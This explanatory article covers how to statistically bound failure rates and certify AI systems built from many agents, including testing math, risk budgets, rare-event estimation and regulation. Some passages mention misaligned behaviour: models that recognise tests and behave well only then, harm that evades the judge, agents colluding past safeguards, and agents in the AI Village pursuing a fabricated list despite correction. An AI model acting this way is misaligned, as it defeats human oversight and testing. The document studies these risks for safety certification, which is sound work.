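Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is above about $3/n$. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $3/n$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version of this calculation, which gives about $3.7/n$.

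*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes that 2,000 runs of a model typically show no failure, but that a count of zero doesn't establish the failure rate. By the $3/n$ rule, zero failures in 2,000 runs is compatible with any failure rate up to 0.15%. If two models both show no failures, testers can't tell which one is safer.

Suppose an operator lets a system of 100 components fail on at most one run in 10,000, and divides that limit equally among the components. Each component may then fail at most once in a million runs. Confirming this takes about 3 million failure-free tests per component, or 300 million in all, whereas confirming the system's limit by testing the assembled system takes only about 30,000 failure-free runs.

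Most of that difference comes from requiring separate proof for every component. If component $i$ fails at rate $p_i$ and testers run each component $n$ times, the chance of seeing no failures in any component is at most $e^{-n(p_1+\dots+p_{100})}$. That chance is below 5% whenever the rates add up to more than $3/n$. So 30,000 tests of each component, with no failures in any of them, are enough to show that the rates add up to at most 1 in 10,000.

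| What the testers do | Clean tests per component or system | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hold each of 100 components to 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 million |
| Test 100 components and pool the results | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Test the assembled system | 30,000 | 30,000 |

If a run of the system uses every component once, the last two options need about the same amount of computation. But only someone who has all the test records can pool them. Each component's own record supports a limit of 1 in 10,000, so an operator who added up the limits on a hundred certificates would get a limit of 1% for the system.

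Good components can also fail the separate tests by chance. If every component fails once in 10 million runs, ten times less often than its limit allows, testers should still expect about 30 failures in 300 million tests. With these components, the assembled system would have a 74% chance of completing its 30,000 runs without a failure. Testers could continue testing a component after it fails, but one failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

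Clean test runs bound how often harm happens, but not how large it is. To bound expected shortfall (ES), testers also need a maximum loss. If a spending limit caps an agent's loss at 100,000 dollars, 30,000 clean runs bound its 99% ES at $100{,}000\times0.0001/0.01$, or 1,000 dollars.

### What tests of the whole system miss

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the tests are independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a language model's outputs are not always independent. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times. If failure depends only on the scenario, the 30,000 runs provide only as much information as 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.01%.

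The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, twice as many tests are needed. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never catches. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) warns that a capable misaligned system could do harm that evades the judge.

A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. If it recognised 99 tests in every 100 and always behaved well on those, 30,000 clean runs would include only 300 informative ones, and its failure rate on runs it didn't recognise as tests could be as high as 1%. If it recognised every test, the runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in deployment.

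Some inputs are too rare to appear in a test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a type of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

Such inputs may also be more common in deployment than in testing, especially if attackers look for them. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. So even if test inputs resemble real ones overall, their tails may differ.

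### A component alone and in its place

Component tests have all these problems and one more, because a component's inputs in the finished system come from its neighbours. If $f(x)$ is the chance that it fails on input $x$, its failure rate in the system is

$$p=\mathbb E[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is whatever the neighbours send. A test with different inputs measures a different average.

Suppose an agent fails on one ordinary input in a million, but on one in 100 when the input is garbled. If the agent before it garbles one input in 1,000, the second agent fails about 11 times in a million. That is 11 times the rate an accurate test on ordinary inputs would give. The rate can change whenever somebody updates the first agent.

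Even inputs that aren't garbled can have this effect. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An agent that paraphrases a user's request before passing it on could cause the same kind of change.

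Neighbours can also change an agent's behaviour by example, as teammates' accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments.

Engineers sometimes handle this with assume-guarantee reasoning, where each component is claimed to be safe only for inputs that meet a stated condition. The system fails only if an input breaks the condition or a component fails despite a good input, so testers can add the two probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes this approach for language-model agents and works through illustrative figures for a caregiver robot. One safeguard it cites recalled 90.1% of the relevant safety rules on a benchmark. A filter that stops nine-tenths of bad inputs makes them ten times rarer, which is useful but far from enough to turn an ordinary error into a one-in-a-million event.

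### Dividing a limit along a pipeline

Shabadi and Alur avoid much of this problem by testing each agent on the outputs of the agent before it. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, chooses the safest pipeline from many possible ones and estimates its value-at-risk (VaR) from samples, without access to the agents' internal workings.

An agent graph represents the choices. Each point is a stage of the work, such as when a drone has reached a certain room, and each arrow is an agent that takes the work from one stage to the next. The arrows never form a loop, and every path from start to finish is a possible pipeline. A pipeline's loss is the largest loss that any of its agents causes.

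To bound that loss, they divide the permitted tail probability $e$ among the agents, so that $e_1+\dots+e_m=e$. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1-e}\big(\max(L_1,\dots,L_m)\big)\le\max_i\mathrm{VaR}_{1-e_i}(L_i).$$

This is the union bound, the argument behind the earlier inequality for sums of losses. It holds no matter how the losses depend on one another.

The bound depends on how the operator divides $e$ among the agents. Suppose two agents share a tail probability of 10%. With 5% each, the first agent's VaR is 12 and the second's is 4, so the bound is 12. If the first gets 9% and the second 1%, their VaRs might be 8 and 7, and the bound falls to 8. The riskier agent should usually get the larger share.

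Trying every division of the tail probability on every path would take far too long, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Shabadi and Alur instead use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller problems. They cut the tail probability into equal slices, say 100 slices of 0.1%, and work through the stages in order. For each stage and each number of slices used so far, the algorithm stores the partial path with the lowest VaR bound, along with that bound and a sample of the path's outputs. To extend the path, it runs the next agent on those outputs, assigns that agent some of the remaining slices, and takes the larger of the old bound and the agent's VaR as the new bound. The running time grows with the square of the number of stages and the square of the number of slices.

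Independence affects only how close the bound is to the true figure. If the agents' losses are independent and there are enough samples and slices, the bound for a tail probability $e$ is no higher than the best pipeline's VaR at confidence level $1-e+e^2/2$. For a 90% VaR, the bound is at most the 90.5% VaR. If eight agents always have identical losses, the best division gives each of them 1.25%, and the bound is the 98.75% VaR. Correlation could therefore lead the operator to reject a safe pipeline, but not to accept an unsafe one.

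Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is reasonable for losses that measure safety, fairness or privacy, because these depend on how an agent behaves and not on whether it succeeds. That seems doubtful when agents share a base model, or when one controller leaves a drone at an awkward angle as it enters the next room. The proof that the chosen path is nearly optimal also assumes that an agent's loss doesn't depend on the path that led to it. In practice, the algorithm could discard a partial path that would have given later agents easier inputs.

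The experiments used controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and no language models. The tasks were moving a point through 16 rooms with obstacles, flying a drone between rooms, picking up an object with a robotic arm, and carrying boxes on a limited battery. In all four, the algorithm chose the same path as an exhaustive search. When Shabadi and Alur checked the algorithm's 90% VaR estimates on 10,000 new runs, the loss stayed within the estimate in 89.8% to 91.2% of those runs. For the 16 rooms, the eight agents got shares ranging from zero to 2.3%.

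They also tested correlated losses with an artificial pipeline. Each agent's loss was a mix of a shared random number $C$ and a private one $X_i$,

$$L_i=rC+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,X_i,$$

where both numbers follow a normal distribution. The estimates remained reasonable up to $r=0.5$ and broke down at $r=1$. Since two such losses have a correlation of $r^2$, the first figure is a correlation of only 0.25. Hossain and colleagues found an average of 0.56 between the errors of leading language models.

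These tests used tail probabilities of 5% to 20%, and the method's guarantee becomes very weak for rarer events. For the 16 rooms, with 100 slices and 10,000 samples, the formula has an error margin of 39 percentage points at 95% confidence, so it guarantees that the loss stays within the 90% VaR estimate on only about 51% of runs. The actual estimates were much better than that, but an operator who needs a guarantee can't rely on them. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 billion samples. Counting failures directly takes far fewer samples, because the $3/n$ bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tests.

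### When testers know everything except the dependence

Suppose, more generously, that testers know each component's loss distribution exactly but have never run the components together. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the worst cases for a bank whose total loss is the sum of separate losses. The worst possible ES for the total is, as before, the sum of the separate ES figures. The worst possible VaR can't exceed that sum, but gets very close to it as the number of components grows.

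For example, suppose two components each lose 10, 20 and 30 on their three worst runs, and all six losses fall on the same three runs. If the largest losses coincide, as do the smallest, the totals are 20, 40 and 60. If one component's order is reversed, every total is 40. The average, and hence the ES, is 40 in both cases, but VaR just inside this tail is the smallest of the three totals, so it rises from 20 to 40. With more components, the totals are easier to make nearly equal, and the VaR approaches the ES. The pattern of 89 failures at a time had this effect for the hundred components, with a VaR of 89 against a summed ES of 90.

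Embrechts and colleagues give figures for losses that exceed $x$ with probability $(1+x)^{-2}$, at the 99.9% level.

| Figure | 8 components | 56 components |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible VaR | 31 | 53 |
| Sum of the separate VaRs | 245 | 1,715 |
| Highest possible VaR | 465 | 3,454 |
| Sum of the separate ESs | 498 | 3,486 |

With eight components, the system's VaR could be anywhere from 31 to 465, and further tests of the components alone would not narrow that range. Banks often added up the VaRs and deducted 10% to 30% for diversification. Doing the same here would give about 170 to 220, less than half of the worst case.

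The worst VaR depends only on how the losses combine in the tail. Embrechts and colleagues point out that it may therefore occur even when the risks are uncorrelated or only mildly correlated overall, so a low correlation between two agents' everyday mistakes doesn't rule it out. Limits on the variance of the total loss can narrow the range of possible VaRs, but testers would need to run the components together to justify those limits.

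When components have different distributions, the rearrangement algorithm can approximate the range numerically for about 1,000 components. It lists each component's possible losses in a column and repeatedly reorders the values within each column to make the row totals as equal as possible. The algorithm treats the distributions as known, and Embrechts and colleagues say that a full analysis should add the uncertainty from estimating them. For rare failures, that uncertainty may be larger than the uncertainty about dependence between components.

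### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn something even from a test without failures if they can measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a harmful output. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

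Their method converts each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and calculates the share of queries above each score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of that share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the top ten scores and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$, and extending the line assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least about 1.7%.

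Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts were very far off, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one sampled answer in a whole deployment would match a harmful text, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

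These forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, with queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts labeled as toxic in a dataset, and measured the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace the errors to several causes. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high, and a curved tail can make it too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast is too low, because the line describes only the common inputs. This last error is the most worrying for catastrophes, and a better forecasting formula can't correct it if common inputs carry no information about the rare ones.

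Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead, fine-tuning it so that its worst scores lie closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of 3.2. However, a forecast can also become accurate because the model gets worse. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the error fell sharply while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Training also requires large sets of example inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

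### Making failures common enough to count

Angell and colleagues estimate very low failure probabilities directly, using importance sampling. They adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that fails more often. They then sample answers from that version and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. For example, if the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the original does so once in 10,000, the harmful answers get an average weight of one in 1,000. With this method, they estimated probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple counting would take.

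Their results also show how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per question. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the unsafe version by changing the model's weights, and test the method on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. Averaged over events, the error at the 95th percentile was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. But if the unsafe version rarely fails in one of the ways the original can, the estimate may be much too low, and nothing in the samples would reveal the error.

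Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid that by sampling only from the original model. They pause many answers partway through, group them, copy those that seem likely to become harmful, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so the estimate is right on average however they choose the groups. They tested the method on text from single models. An operator could try it on whole runs of a system, if it could save and copy the state of every agent, file and message.

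In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compare methods for estimating the probability of failures that occur between one time in 100,000 and one in a billion, using small models of one to four layers. Some methods that search for inputs that trigger a failure found none, so they estimated its probability as zero. Another method avoided this but tended to overestimate the probability. They suggest that cautious auditors might prefer the overestimates, and that their own less biased method suits cases where false alarms are a serious problem.

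Nazeri and colleagues instead search a model's possible answers and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it can prove that a model exceeds a set limit on that probability. It can't prove that a model stays within the limit, because the search may have missed other harmful answers. All these estimates concern one model's responses, usually to a fixed input, and don't include harm caused by interactions between components.

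### Testing the steps to a catastrophe

Suppose a system will run a million times next year, and its operator wants at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe in that year. The chance per run must then be at most one in 100 million, and confirming that by direct testing would take 300 million clean runs, or 300 years of normal use. In general, a 1% limit requires 300 times as many clean tests as there will be real runs. Direct tests can reasonably support a limit of one in 10,000, or one in a million if runs are cheap, but not the limits most people would want for a catastrophe.

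Testers need far fewer tests if a catastrophe has to pass through several steps. Suppose a large fraud requires a payment agent to propose a false payment and a reviewing agent to approve it. Testers run the payment agent 30,000 times, and it never proposes one. They then give the reviewer 3,000 false payments, and it rejects them all. Testers can now be at least 90% confident that the payment agent proposes a false payment in at most one in 10,000 runs and that the reviewer approves at most one in 1,000 of them. Multiplying these bounds limits the probability of the fraud to one in 10 million per run, using 33,000 tests instead of the 30 million needed to test the whole system directly.

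This calculation doesn't assume that the agents fail independently, but the false payments used in the second test must resemble those that the first agent would propose. If both agents share a model, the reviewer might reject every false payment that a human tester invents and still approve half of those that deceive the first agent. The true limit would then be one in 20,000. Because the first agent never failed in testing, the testers have no real examples to use. An unsafe version of that agent could supply some, though it might not fail in the same ways.

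Tests of the parts can therefore support the claim that one known route to a catastrophe is very unlikely, provided that testers examine each step under the conditions that the earlier failures would create. To estimate the total risk, they still have to add up the probabilities of all the routes. If an attacker can steal the account's password and pay the money out directly, neither agent is involved, and testing the agents would not reveal the danger.

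## How should an AI system built from many components be certified?

Tests can show that one known route to a catastrophe is very unlikely, but someone still has to decide which routes to consider, add up their probabilities and judge whether the total is acceptable. Certification is the formal process for doing this. Existing AI rules mostly apply this process to one model or product at a time.

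### What current rules assess

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), its existing rules already cover, in principle, the extra risks of using tools and planning several steps ahead. Guidance from the European Commission applies two sets of rules to agents. The first covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and imposes safety requirements from December 2027 or August 2028 on agents whose intended use makes them high-risk. The second covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools.

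Article 9 of the Act requires both the risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable. For models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. A developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what the model can do, and then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Neither text gives a formula for calculating overall risk.

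These totals also cover only one system or one model. If agents from three companies trade with one another, no provider has to add up the risk of the group. The training threshold does not depend on how many copies run at once, since 10,000 copies of a model need no more training than one. Nugteren points out in a policy brief that Singapore's framework for agents does recognise system-level risks, such as one agent's mistake quickly spreading to others.

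The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. OpenAI's framework also covers agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do. None of the three limits the total risk from all copies of a model.

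| Rules | What they assess | Is there a total? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | One AI system | Yes, a judgement of the overall remaining risk |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules and the Code | One model | Yes, a judgement of the overall systemic risk |
| Anthropic (2025) | One model | No |
| OpenAI (2025) | One model or agentic system | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | One model | No |

### How other industries divide a safety target

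Aviation has the most explicit method. When regulators wrote their guidance for large airliners, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore aimed for at most one accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could each destroy it, so they limited each condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

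A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of parts causes it. Every cause of the same effect counts toward the same limit, so engineers can't meet the limit by dividing a system into more parts. The weak point is the assumed number of failure conditions. If there were 1,000, the same limit would permit one accident per million hours, which is ten times the target rate. Nobody knows how many catastrophic failure conditions a large group of AI agents has.

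Aviation regulators also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. That rule carries over well to AI, and a system whose agents all run on one base model would often break it. The numerical limits carry over less well. Manufacturers have failure rates for pumps and wiring, but regulators don't accept a failure rate for mistakes in software. Instead, they require a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more harm. No known process for training AI models gives comparable assurance, so AI certification has to rely more heavily on tests.

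For cars, the standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may meet a grade D requirement with two redundant parts that each meet only grade B, if the parts are sufficiently independent. One part's failure must not cause the other's, and no single cause may disable both. Engineers write the reduced grade as B(D) to show that the original requirement was grade D. They still have to test the combined parts to grade D.

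Two agents that check each other's work should meet the same condition before either gets a looser threshold. Hossain and colleagues found that even leading models from different developers tend to err together, so many pairs would fail it. The label B(D) is also worth copying, because if a component's certificate includes the system limit behind its threshold, another operator is less likely to reuse the component in a system where that threshold is too loose.

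Before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, nuclear engineers mostly assessed one reactor at a time. In the accident, a tsunami cut the power to several reactors at once, and three melted down. Hydrogen from reactor 3 then flowed through shared ventilation pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, even though reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. An assessment of reactor 4 alone could hardly have included that explosion. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency published methods for assessing all the reactors on a site together, including their shared equipment and the ways an accident can spread between them.

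For AI, the equivalent of a nuclear site is the full set of components that share a model, an account or a message channel. A nuclear site has a fence and a fixed number of reactors, but an operator can double a fleet of agents in a day and connect it to agents that nobody has assessed.

### Who can test the whole system?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, divides systems by who governs the agents. In the simplest case, one organisation controls all the agents and can test the system as a whole. In a federated system, several organisations agree on common rules, as in a marketplace. In an open environment, agents interact with unknown parties on the internet, and no shared authority governs them.

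Federated systems can fail even when each company has tested its own agent. In the report's example, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither company can find the problem alone because neither can inspect the other's agent. The report recommends that participants commit to joint tests in a shared environment. Without one, a company can test its agent against imitations of the others, but the results depend on how well it has guessed their design.

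The report advises operators in open environments to assume that any other agent may be hostile. They can restrict what their own agents can do, or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature. Nobody in an open environment can add up the whole group's losses, so an operator can at most certify a limit on the harm its own agents can do.

A system can also change category without any decision by its operator. If a company builds a help desk for people and a customer sends an AI agent to use it, the system now includes an agent the company has never tested.

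*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for making a safety case when one developer controls the system. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer first defines the whole system and its setting, lists the outcomes the system must not cause, and justifies any assumptions about how people will use it. The developer then divides the system into subsystems, assesses the risk from each one alone, and finally assesses the risk from their interactions.

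That final step covers the harm that component thresholds leave out, but it has had less attention than the others. For instance, *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) presents a detailed argument, but for a single agent working inside an AI company. Testers act as a hostile model and try to steal data, and the developer uses the results to estimate the risk in deployment. A similar argument for a group of agents would also have to cover agents that help each other get past the safeguards.

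### Limits on expected shortfall and on irreversible harm

A safety case needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Nagaraj and Lee propose one with two parts. For each kind of harm $X_k$, such as lost money or leaked data, the expected shortfall (ES) must stay within a limit $B_k$. The probability of an irreversible catastrophe must also stay below a cap $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{ES}_c(X_k)\le B_k\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad \Pr(\text{irreversible catastrophe})\le\varepsilon.$$

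An operator can't buy a higher cap by reducing some other harm.

They tested the rule on simulated customer-service sessions, with a limit of $2,500 on financial loss at the 99% level. Without safeguards, the value-at-risk (VaR) was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall (ES) about $166,000. They then strengthened both the review of the agent's riskiest actions and the measures that make losses easier to reverse or contain. The VaR fell below $2,500, but the ES levelled off above that limit.

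Catastrophic transfers still got through on about 0.066% of sessions, no matter how much review was added. Each one was irreversible and cost at least 50,000 dollars, so these transfers alone put the ES at $50{,}000\times0.00066/0.01=3{,}300$ dollars or more. Because they happen on fewer than 1% of sessions, a regulator using a VaR limit would have approved the design.

At a million sessions a year, the design's rate of 0.066% would mean about 660 irreversible catastrophes. The design still meets the cap in Nagaraj and Lee's example of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions, which would permit 1,000 a year. They conclude that a per-session cap is not a meaningful safeguard at realistic volumes. An operator could instead set a yearly limit and divide it by the number of sessions, but the resulting per-session limit would often be too low to confirm by testing.

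The ES limit has the same weakness when it applies to single sessions. A 99% ES limit of 2,500 dollars allows a loss of 80,000 dollars, the median for a catastrophic transfer in the simulation, in about 0.031% of sessions, or about 310 times a year. Certification therefore needs limits on total losses over a longer period as well as limits per session.

Limits per session also miss failures that happen in many sessions at once. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80, the simulated system breached none of its limits, even though the total for a fleet of agents depends heavily on that correlation. They recommend separate limits for the fleet. In their tests, a moderate attack that made everything somewhat worse at once breached every limit, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, while most attacks on a single weakness breached only some. Testers who try only one extreme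 attack at a time could miss this vulnerability.

### Is prevention the only thing that works?

Nagaraj and Lee make the stronger claim that only prevention, and no amount of detection or reversal, can make irreversible harm acceptable. They define prevention as making the harmful action impossible, for example by withholding a permission.

Their proof is short. Suppose that catastrophes happen on a share $p$ of runs and each costs at least $h$. If review and reversal reduce every other loss to zero, the catastrophic losses remain, and for $p\le 1-c$ the ES can't fall below

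$$\frac{h\,p}{1-c}.$$

In the worst attack scenario of their example, $p$ is about 0.59% and $h$ is 50,000 dollars, so the bound is about 29,700 dollars. The simulated figure is about 148,000 dollars because many of the losses are much larger than 50,000 dollars. Both are far above the 2,500-dollar limit, so a designer can reject the system before deciding how much review to add.

The proof assumes that review never stops the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and note that if review blocks the action with probability $q$, the bound shrinks by a factor of $1-q$. To bring the ES down from 148,000 dollars to the limit of 2,500, review would have to stop about 98.3% of catastrophic transfers. One reviewer that catches 90% isn't enough, but two independent reviewers of that quality would miss only 1%, which lowers the ES to about 1,500 dollars. If a tenth of each reviewer's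 misses have a common cause, however, about 1.8% of the transfers would get past both, and the ES would be about 2,700 dollars, just above the limit.

So review can sometimes replace prevention, but only if the reviewers are very good and rarely fail together. The action also has to wait for their approval, because the proof still holds for any review that happens after the action.

The line between review and prevention is also less sharp than the claim suggests. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if an irreversible action has to go through a separate path that has its own authorisation and no AI agents. But the person who approves the action on that path can make mistakes too.

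Even strong prevention may leave some catastrophes. In the cheapest acceptable design that Nagaraj and Lee calculate, prevention removes about 99.15% of the catastrophic loss. Their model treats this as shrinking every catastrophic loss. If prevention instead blocked 99.15% of the transfers and let the rest through at full size, the expected shortfall would be the same, but about 50 catastrophes would still happen in a million sessions under the worst attack scenario. An agent that lacks a permission can also get another agent to use it, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authority again at every step that needs a permission.

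### A certification, step by step

Suppose a company wants to certify a system that handles its payments. The figures in this example are invented. One agent reads invoices, one makes payments and one issues refunds. A fourth reviews large payments before the bank sends them. A run is one working day, so there are 250 runs a year.

The company's board first sets two limits for the whole system. The 99% ES of a day's total loss may not exceed 100,000 dollars, and the chance of an irreversible loss above 5 million dollars may not exceed 1% a year, which is one in 25,000 per day. The board also defines the system as everything that can move the company's money, so that nobody can meet the limits by moving a risky agent outside the system.

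Next, the operator divides the ES limit into risk budgets. Let $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ be the losses that the three agents cause by themselves. Let $S$ be the loss from shocks that hit all of them at once, and $I$ any further loss that arises only from their interaction. The total loss $L$ is then at most the sum of all five, and because ES is subadditive,

$$\mathrm{ES}(L)\le \mathrm{ES}(L_1)+\mathrm{ES}(L_2)+\mathrm{ES}(L_3)+\mathrm{ES}(S)+\mathrm{ES}(I).$$

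Interaction and shared shocks therefore get their own budgets, as if they were components. The reviewing agent needs no budget here because it moves no money.

| Source of loss | Budget (99% ES) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 15,000 dollars | 12,000 dollars |
| Payment agent | 25,000 dollars | 21,000 dollars |
| Refund agent | 10,000 dollars | 8,000 dollars |
| Interaction | 30,000 dollars | 24,000 dollars |
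| Shared shock | 20,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Total | 100,000 dollars | 85,000 dollars |

The figure for shared shocks is an assumption, because component tests would almost never include a faulty update to the model that all the agents use. The operator assumes one such shock in ten years, or 2,500 working days, costing 500,000 dollars. That gives an ES of $500{,}000\times0.0004/0.01=20{,}000$ dollars.

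Common causes also matter for the catastrophe cap, which relies on the reviewer. Suppose that the payment agent proposes a catastrophic payment on one day in 1,000, and that the reviewer misses 1% of the false payments that human testers invent. If its misses are unrelated to the payment agent's errors, a catastrophe happens on one day in 100,000, well within the cap. But suppose that 10% of the false payments have a cause that also deceives the reviewer. The daily rate is then

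$$0.001\times(0.1+0.9\times0.01)=0.0109\%,$$

or about one in 9,200, and the system fails. The operator could move the reviewer to a different model and give it information that the payment agent doesn't have. If that reduces the shared part to 2%, the rate falls to about one in 33,600. The system passes, with about a quarter of the cap left for every other route to a catastrophe.

The operator then tests the assembled system. If no catastrophe occurs in 75,000 independent simulated days, the operator can be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below one in 25,000 days. The operator also records the total loss for each day, much as a supervisor consolidates the accounts of an insurance group, and subtracts the losses that the agents cause separately to estimate the loss from their interaction.

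Certification tests should cover more than ordinary simulated days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding faults on purpose, such as corrupted messages, contradictory tool results and agents that stop responding, to see whether the system keeps them from spreading. Some tests should also run for weeks without a reset, because a test that ends each evening would show only the beginning of a problem that lasts for days. The same report describes the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies shared a chat and a file system. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

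Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The company might therefore start with simulated money, move to small real payments, and raise the limits only if the results match the earlier estimates.

The certificate lists the version of every model, prompt and tool, because it holds only for that combination. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent updates its model. In separate tests, the agent's ES rises from 8,000 to 9,000 dollars, which is still within its budget. In the assembled system, the new version refunds some payments that the payment agent has already cancelled, and the ES for interaction rises from 24,000 to 37,000 dollars. That is 7,000 dollars over the interaction budget, but the three agents have 8,000 dollars of unused budget between them. The total is now 99,000 dollars, so the operator can move unused budget from the agents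 to interaction and keep the certificate. The operator cannot make such an exchange with the catastrophe cap.

Improving one component can make the system breach its cap. Suppose the reviewer gets a new model that halves its miss rate on invented payments to 0.5%, but the payment agent uses the same model. If the shared part goes back up to 10%, a catastrophe happens about one day in 9,600, which is above the cap.

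Nagaraj and Lee likewise treat a new version of the base model as a reason to validate the system again. Changes in permissions matter too. In an example from the Australian report, a company lowers a buying agent's spending limit during a negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. Safeguards outside the models can need less retesting. For example, the operator doesn't have to retest a daily payment limit that the bank enforces, because it still works after any update to the agents.

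### Cost, responsibility and false precision

One objection is that this kind of certification takes too many resources. The number of possible states grows very quickly as agents are added, and testers have to repeat each run many times because the results vary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the computation required can become prohibitive. Regulators also have limited capacity. The European Union gained the power to demand access to advanced models in August 2026, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

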